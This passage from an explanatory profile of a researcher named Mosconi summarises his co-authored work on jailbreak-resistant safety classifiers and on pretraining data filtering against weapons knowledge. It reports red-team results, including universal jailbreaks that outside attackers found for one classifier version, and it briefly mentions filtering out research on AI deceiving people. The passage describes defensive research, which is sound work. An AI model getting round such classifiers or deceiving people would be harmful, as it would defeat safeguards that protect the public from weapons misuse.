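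The evidence on safety is weaker. Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries on the final system and found one vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, but one is a very small count. At the old design's rate, the same number of queries would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Skilled attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use systems that start with a probe.

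Mosconi is not an author of the 2026 paper, and neither are Gopal and Graham. Its contribution statement has no entry for domain expertise. The paper changed how the classifiers process a conversation but reused the existing approach to rules and training data, so Mosconi's absence does not suggest that he had left the company.

### Filtering the training data

Mosconi's third credit is *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which also uses classifiers, here to filter pretraining data in an attempt to keep knowledge about weapons out of a model. He is fifth of eleven authors. The post has no contribution statement, so his part in it is unknown.

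The group used a small classifier of the same kind to score every document in a model's training data, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one model on the filtered data and the other on the unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the reported 33% reduction. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant loss.

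In a trial on artificial examples, a large model given written instructions was the best classifier of harmful documents. But when the group added it as a second check on the real data, the model trained on the filtered data unexpectedly did slightly better on the dangerous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that instructions define what counts as harmful less well than labelled examples do.

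The experiment shows that filtering can work selectively, but the models had little knowledge of the subject to begin with. It also did not test how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore through further training or by supplying it in the prompt. Jerry Wei, a lead author of both classifier papers, later explained on X why Anthropic had not chosen filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. He said that removing only very specific material had a small effect, and that removing enough to matter would have made the models much less useful for science. In its research on another method, GRAM, Anthropic concedes that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any technique to separate them cleanly.

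### Public statements on AI safety

Mosconi's only known interview on AI safety is the podcast with David Orban, which predates all three publications. He does not seem to have given press interviews on the subject in English or Italian.

Mosconi's publications are a poor guide to his personal opinions because each presents a group's position. Sharma and colleagues, for example, argue that stopping universal jailbreaks would greatly reduce the danger of AI-assisted weapons once models are capable enough to pose that danger. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers might also filter out research describing how an AI could deceive people. Mosconi is a co-author of both papers, but neither attributes these arguments to him in particular.
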